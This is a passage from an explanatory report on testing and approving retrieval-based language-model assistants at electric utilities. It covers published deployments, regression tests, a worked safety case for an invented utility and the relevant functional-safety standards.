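The team tested the chatbot on about 100 questions and answers, which they selected and revised from a larger set written by a language model. Most of the larger set was poor because the questions were too vague. An automatic judge graded the chatbot's answers, and people checked only a very small subset. The two sets of grades correlated at 0.79, but the judge often gave empty responses a score of 0.2. Booth and colleagues conclude that such tools help during development but can't replace rigorous human grading. They don't publish an accuracy figure.

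The report's one worked example compares the chatbot with two public ones on the steps for running a network scan. The chatbot's answer follows the guide far more closely and cites a page. But one step tells the user to click without naming what to click, perhaps because the guide shows an icon there and the chatbot, according to the report, can't use information in images. The report also says that the chatbot can't hold a conversation, struggles with questions such as who wrote a publication, and may still invent answers.

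The June 2025 draft still listed secure logging as future work. The team considered the risk from false answers minimal because NIST's researchers should be able to spot them, but the report describes no test of that assumption. It might be reasonable for people who write cybersecurity guidance, but a utility shouldn't assume that a technician beside a capacitor bank would also spot false answers.

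### What power companies have published

The best-known deployment is at Diablo Canyon, a California nuclear plant run by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) describes it as reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The startup Atomic Canyon makes the product, Neutron Enterprise. Its staff first spent a few weeks watching employees work.

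PG&E introduced its assistant in stages, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). The first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add internal documents and more employees in the third quarter of 2025. The software runs at the plant without cloud access, so internal documents stay on site. Starting with public documents is a sensible way to limit leaks, but it doesn't test retrieval from the near-identical internal procedures that come later.

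Atomic Canyon's chief executive said the search wasn't risky, because workers who don't find what they need can return to the old method. That fallback helps when a search fails, but not when a summary is wrong and looks right. A state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the media, made two fact-finding visits and reported no safety concerns.

The public figures are about time. PG&E estimated that staff spent 15,000 hours a year searching its records. A PG&E vice president told Business Insider (2026) that, in one valve repair, the tool could cut the time to gather documents from about 180 days to 40. PG&E and Atomic Canyon don't appear to have published an error rate, a test set or results on abstention.

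Ontario Power Generation has published more. Besides the retrieval scores described earlier, Mercier and colleagues report that the median task took 8.3 minutes with the assistant and 14.2 without it. Reviewers accepted the source support for 80% of responses, compared with 62% with the manual method. Only nine people took part in the timed tasks, and none of the differences in rates the researchers tested was statistically significant.

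They also combined failures and abstentions into one figure, which fell from 14% to 7%. A utility should count the two separately, because a drop in abstentions could mean that the assistant is guessing more often. The remaining failures included outdated procedures and near-duplicate screen codes, much like the first rows of the invented utility's failure list. Even this study gives no rate of wrong answers that the invented utility could compare with its limits, so operators have little choice but to produce their own evidence.

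### Changes that reopen validation

A regression test repeats an earlier test to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. The utility should decide in advance which tests each change requires, or the team will be tempted to skip them when an update is urgent.

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It uses the same passages differently | All answer, abstention and guardrail tests; a new expert sample for the judge; a new sealed set |
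| Prompt | An instruction to be brief removes conditions | Missing warnings, abstention, forbidden text in the passages |
| Index, splitting or search | Passages disappear for one type of document | Retrieval by group, abstention, access rights |
| Routine document update | An old revision stays, or a new one is unreadable | Register comparison, a fixed set of questions, one question per important change |
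| New document collection | Similar names and missing labels | Document checks, paired-site questions, silent running |
| New group of users | Different wording, permissions and skills | Access rights, questions in their words, a seeded-error trial |
| Guardrail or threshold | More false blocks or more misses | Both error rates, urgent questions, overlap with other filters |

Mercier and colleagues say that their checks before each document update reduced the faults that updates introduced. But a fixed set of questions can't cover documents that didn't exist when the team wrote the questions. The Advanced Photon Source added its internal wikis and its records of lost beam time to the live index after the researchers had frozen the test collection. Those two sources account for nearly three-quarters of the documents in the index, though less than a tenth of the text. Sainju and colleagues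 state that their results don't cover these sources.

Even a model upgrade that looks small needs a full test. Booth and colleagues planned to move to a newer Llama model of the same size within weeks, noting its reported performance. That performance could be a good reason to try the new model, but it doesn't show how the model will handle the centre's own documents. The invented utility would run the new model silently beside the old one, have experts read every answer that got worse, and keep the old version ready in case it must switch back. If the vendor plans to withdraw the old version on a fixed date, testing has to finish before then, or the assistant goes back to showing only links.

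## Building the safety case and using engineering standards

The invented utility now has a statement of use, a failure list and results from several kinds of test, but nobody has yet argued that these justify letting staff use the assistant. The utility can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

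*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations require safety cases in industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. A transmission utility probably has no such duty for a document assistant, but a short safety case takes little effort and helps the utility check whether the evidence supports the decision it wants to make.

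### A short safety case for class 1

A safety case starts with a claim, which an argument divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The safety case also states its assumptions, which the argument relies on without showing they are true. Many engineers draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, but a table is enough for a small system.

Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because safety depends on the surrounding system and its hazards. A 4% error rate could be harmless for part numbers but lethal for waiting times.

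The invented utility's main claim is that version 1.0 of the assistant is acceptably safe when trained staff use it for class 1 questions (drafting and look-up). The utility supports this by arguing that few answers are wrong, that each wrong answer wastes only time, and that staff can work without the assistant.

| Supporting claim | Evidence (invented results) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8% of answers are wrong | About 10 wrong answers out of 285; upper bound 7.5% | The test questions resemble the ones staff ask |
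| 8% is a reasonable limit | The assistant saves 5 minutes per question | A wrong answer takes about 100 minutes to discover and correct |
| A wrong answer costs only time | The assistant is read-only; the utility sorted its uses by consequence | Class 3 questions get a link and no written answer |
| Staff can work without the assistant | Staff completed ten set tasks with the ordinary search | They keep practising |

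### Which assumption defeats the claim

The team should now attack the case by supposing that each assumption is false and checking whether the main claim survives.

If a wrong answer takes 200 minutes to correct, the limit falls to 5.5%. The measured error rate of 3.5% would still be below the limit, but the upper bound of 7.5% would exceed it. The team can find out how long corrections take by timing them during the pilot.

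The assumption about the test questions is also fragile. All 300 class 1 questions had an answer in the documents, but some real questions don't. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers a fifth of those. If one class 1 question in 50 has no answer, the upper bound rises from 7.5% to 7.9%. If one in 20 has none, the bound is 8.5% and the claim fails. The claim starts to fail at about one in 40. Suppose silent running shows that the true figure is one in 50, so the claim narrowly holds.

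The claim fails because of the assumption about class 3 questions. The two class 3 filters together missed 5.5% of their test cases, so about 400 class 3 questions a year would get a written answer. If 3.5% of those answers are wrong, the assistant would give about 14 wrong answers a year about switching, protection settings or safety. The class 1 test could not have exposed this problem because it contained no class 3 questions.

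If the utility adds the fixed rule for sections that experts have marked, and the filters then miss none of 200 new cases, the result supports a miss rate below about 1.5%. At that rate, the filters could still let through 110 written answers a year. More filter tests would lower that limit only slowly.

The utility should therefore replace the third supporting claim, that class 3 questions never get a written answer. The new claim should be that a wrong written answer to a class 3 question can't injure anyone, because of protection that doesn't depend on the assistant. For capacitor bank 3, that protection could be an interlock that blocks earthing while the bank is charged, and the safety case would then need evidence about the interlock.

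### Safety integrity levels

Engineers rate this kind of protection with IEC 61508, a general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It applies to safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Safety integrity is the probability that such a function works when it should, and the standard divides it into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives the failure bands in the second and third columns below. The last column comes from applying the zero-failure formula to the upper end of each per-demand band.

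| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Tests without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

The per-demand SIL bands apply only to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. The invented assistant receives 20 class 3 questions a day, so the hourly bands would apply, and it would be misleading for a vendor to point out that the assistant's upper bound of 7.5% falls in the per-demand band for SIL 1. Under the hourly bands, even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At 20 questions a day, that is one failure in about 83,000 questions. Showing this would take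 about 250,000 test questions without an error, far more than a few hundred.

Besides a low failure rate, a SIL requires developers to follow the standard's rules for specifying, designing and checking a safety system. The standard includes these requirements because software fails when someone makes a mistake in specifying or building it, not from random wear as hardware does. A utility that buys a base model can't show that the vendor met these requirements.

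The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter about computers in general. Its 2023 guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, doesn't allow a claim that a computer-based system fails less often than about three times in ten demands without a robust justification. The lowest failure rate ONR considers justifiable for a single computer-based safety system is one in 10,000 demands. Supporting that claim by testing alone takes about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, but only about 7,000 at 50%. ONR accepts the lower confidence for modelling a plant's overall risk, but not for showing that a safety system is good enough. A vendor that quotes a number of successful tests should therefore also state the confidence level.

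### Keeping the assistant out of the safety function

The usual approach is to give the assistant no safety function and rely on conventional protection. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) take this approach in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible technology, so that an unknown AI failure can't cause harm, and building several independent layers of defence.

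They also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is a fair warning about the rare failures that matter in a safety function, but it is too broad for everyday errors, whose rate the invented utility has just measured to within a few percentage points.

Rausand lists four properties of a good protection layer. It targets a specific hazardous event, shares no common cause of failure with the other layers, works dependably, and can be checked regularly. An interlock that measures the bank's voltage directly can have all four. A voltage test by the technician is weaker because, if the technician asks the assistant how to do the test or which detector to use, one wrong passage could affect both the waiting time and the test.

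The utility also shouldn't claim too much for several weak layers. ONR tells inspectors to be wary when an operator combines small amounts of credit from several low-integrity computer systems, because the same fault could affect more than one. It says the operator should claim no better than about one failure in ten demands for those systems combined. By that standard, the utility couldn't multiply the miss rates of three filters and present the result as strong protection.

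Advice can affect safety even when the assistant has no safety function. The three nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which causes more reactor trips and puts unnecessary demand on the reactor's safety systems, even though those systems still work as designed.

The effect is easy to calculate:

accidents per year = demands on the protection per year × probability that the protection fails

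Suppose the invented interlock fails on one demand in 100, and someone tries to earth a charged bank once every ten years. An accident would then happen about once every 1,000 years. If wrong answers from the assistant lead people to try it twice a year, an accident would happen about once every 50 years, even though the interlock is unchanged.

The assistant can also weaken the protection itself. If it gives a planner the wrong inspection interval for the interlock, a fault in the interlock may remain for years. The interlock and the assistant would then have a common cause of failure, even though they are not physically connected.

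Independent protection is still useful despite this objection. Without the interlock, two attempts a year would probably cause an accident much sooner. But the safety case has to include the assistant's effect on how often people need the protection and on how well they maintain it. The utility could put all questions about protective equipment in class 3, including questions about its maintenance.

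### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats advice

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by how people use it and by how well existing methods can assure it.

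AI use falls into four main levels. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-relevant system. At level B, engineers use it only to develop such a system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it.

The report also sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can assure class I technology with existing functional safety standards and class II with additional methods. For class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. The report places deep learning models mostly in classes II and III. A general language model from an outside vendor probably belongs in class III.

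The report offers a way to proceed with class III technology only at level D, so its usefulness to a utility depends on whether advice counts as an indirect effect. Looking up stationery codes is clearly at level D. Asking about the interlock's inspection interval looks like level C, where the report has no suitable method for a class III model.

The report also leaves out much of what an assistant does. In functional safety, the preferred way to reduce risk is safer design, followed by protective devices and then information for users. The report covers AI only in protective devices and provides no method for AI that supplies information to users. An assistant arguably supplies such information when it tells staff what a procedure requires.

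### What the other documents add

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain the requirements and entered their work programme in May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. None of the parts appears to have been published by early December. The British standards body BSI describes the scope as unchanged from the original report, so the new series may not cover information for users either.

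**UL 4600** is a US standard built around the safety case. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so an assistant that only advises people is outside its scope. A utility can still borrow its approach to completeness, which is to list topics that a safety case should address. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams should add their own items. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and car engineers still use the standard, as *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) illustrates.

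**AMLAS**, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, model verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues state that it mainly concerns traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. The data and training stages transfer poorly to a commercial base model because they rely on evidence about the training data, which the utility can't inspect. The other four stages transfer well. The utility could also use all six for a small classifier it trains itself, such as the filter for class 3 questions.

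**DNV-RP-0671** comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance services, and applies to AI-enabled systems in general. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, Hafver (2025) distinguishes testing the AI from testing the system that contains it, which is the same as the distinction between a base model and an assistant. He also describes how each organisation can produce its own part of the argument, with "assurance contracts" to keep the parts consistent. For example, the invented utility assumes that its base model won't change without notice, and the vendor's part should include a matching promise.

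The paper by the three nuclear regulators covers AI broadly, including generative language models. It sorts uses by the consequences of failure and by how much the AI does without people. Where failure could be serious but people can check the output before acting, it calls for a robust verification process. Class 2 questions about important equipment seem to fit this case. Checking by planners, who caught 60% of the seeded errors, would hardly be robust enough.

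| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, current | Information | AI in or near safety functions |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Part 1 will contain requirements | All AI, with detail on machine learning |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Requirements for those who adopt it | Products without human supervision |
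| AMLAS | Guide from 2021, journal paper from 2025 | Guidance only | Mainly trained classifiers |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Published September 2023, current | Recommended practice | AI-enabled systems in general |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | Published September 2024 | Neither requirements nor guidance | AI in nuclear applications |

None of these documents binds the invented utility unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding, so the utility should check its contracts and licences before treating all the documents as advice. It should also be sceptical of a vendor that calls a language model assistant "compliant" with any of them, because TS 22440 has no final requirements yet and the nuclear regulators' paper doesn't set any.

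### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters value safety cases because they make reasoning explicit. Paterson and colleagues argue that this matters most for new technology, where there is no established practice and developers have to explain to outsiders why their evidence is sufficient. The class 1 example partly supports this view. The utility already had the class 3 filter test results, but their effect on the approval of class 1 became clear only through a stated assumption.

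Critics reply that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this argument about confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She recommended that analysts try to show the system is unsafe instead.

The critics' best-known evidence is the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and their work became a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards open. An independent adviser also failed to do its job properly.

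One accident can't show that safety cases do more harm than good, and neither side has much experimental evidence. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the operator write them, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". His findings do show that a safety case can be long and independently signed yet leave a serious hazard unexamined. Templates may add to the problem. Paterson and colleagues favour reusable argument patterns but warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous. A language model can produce a polished safety case in minutes, so polish is now even weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the hazards.

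### Independent review and recorded doubts

To counter confirmation bias, ONR's guide requires evidence both that the developers worked to a high standard and that people independent of the supplier have examined the finished system, preferably with different methods. If the reviewers find many faults, the operator has to correct them, find out why its process missed them, look for similar ones and repeat enough of the independent checks. The safety case has to report what the reviewers found and how the operator resolved it.

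The invented utility could apply this on a small scale by asking an engineer from another department, who doesn't report to the project manager, to spend a week trying to defeat the main claim. The engineer would have access to the logs and the live assistant, and would write new questions instead of re-running the team's. Before the utility added the fixed rule, a reviewer who spent an afternoon trying 50 class 3 questions would have had a 94% chance of getting at least one written answer.

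The Nimrod adviser's failure is a reason to check the reviewer too. The report should list what the reviewer tried, including the attempts that found nothing, because a review with no findings is worth very little without that list.

The team should also keep a list of doubts that anyone can add to. For example, if a technician doubts that crews always test for voltage during storms, the entry names the technician, the claim affected, an observation that would settle the doubt, and the person who has to arrange that observation. Nobody may delete an entry. Before approval, the person who signs has to either see each doubt resolved or accept the remaining risk in writing.

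### The decision record

The utility approves or rejects each use separately, because a single decision for all of them would either block safe uses or allow dangerous ones.

| Decision | Meaning | Invented utility's use |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The claims hold and no serious doubt is open | Links to current procedures, now that each link also shows the notices in force |
| Restrict | The claims hold only under certain conditions | Class 1 answers from text and tables; links only for drawings and during declared storms |
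| Repeat | The evidence falls short, but a repair could change that | Class 2 answers, with an error rate of almost 5% against a limit of 1% |
| Reject | No realistic test could justify the use | Written answers on switching, protection settings and safety decisions |

"Repeat" means repairing the assistant and testing it with new questions.

The operations manager signs the safety case, because he or she is responsible for the crews who would suffer from a wrong decision and has the authority to switch the assistant off. The project leader writes the safety case but doesn't approve it. The reviewer signs only the findings, and the security manager signs for access to restricted documents. The vendor supplies evidence but doesn't sign. The record includes any objection to the decision in the objector's own words.

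The record should fit on two pages. It lists the exact version, the permitted users and questions, the error limits and results, the conditions, the unresolved doubts and the expiry date. It also names who can suspend the assistant at night.

**When approval lapses.** DNV's conventional certificates last three to five years, but DNV warns that each new data point could invalidate one for an AI system. Taken literally, that would make approval impossible for an assistant whose documents change every week. The invented utility's base model doesn't learn from use, so routine document updates can go ahead if they pass their fixed checks. Approval lapses in any of these cases:

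- twelve months have passed;
- someone changes the base model, the prompt or another part that requires new validation;
- an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false;
- someone acts unsafely on an answer;
- the monthly expert sample contains too many errors.

The last condition needs a numerical threshold. For example, experts could grade 100 class 1 answers a month, and the utility could suspend class 1 if eight or more are wrong. At the current error rate of 3.5%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 8%, the sample would trigger a suspension in only about 55% of months, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. The utility therefore also needs the expiry date.

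When approval lapses, the software should automatically switch to showing only links. If the assistant kept running until someone remembered to stop it, the expiry date would have no effect. Renewal requires a new signature, based on the current version and the unresolved doubts.
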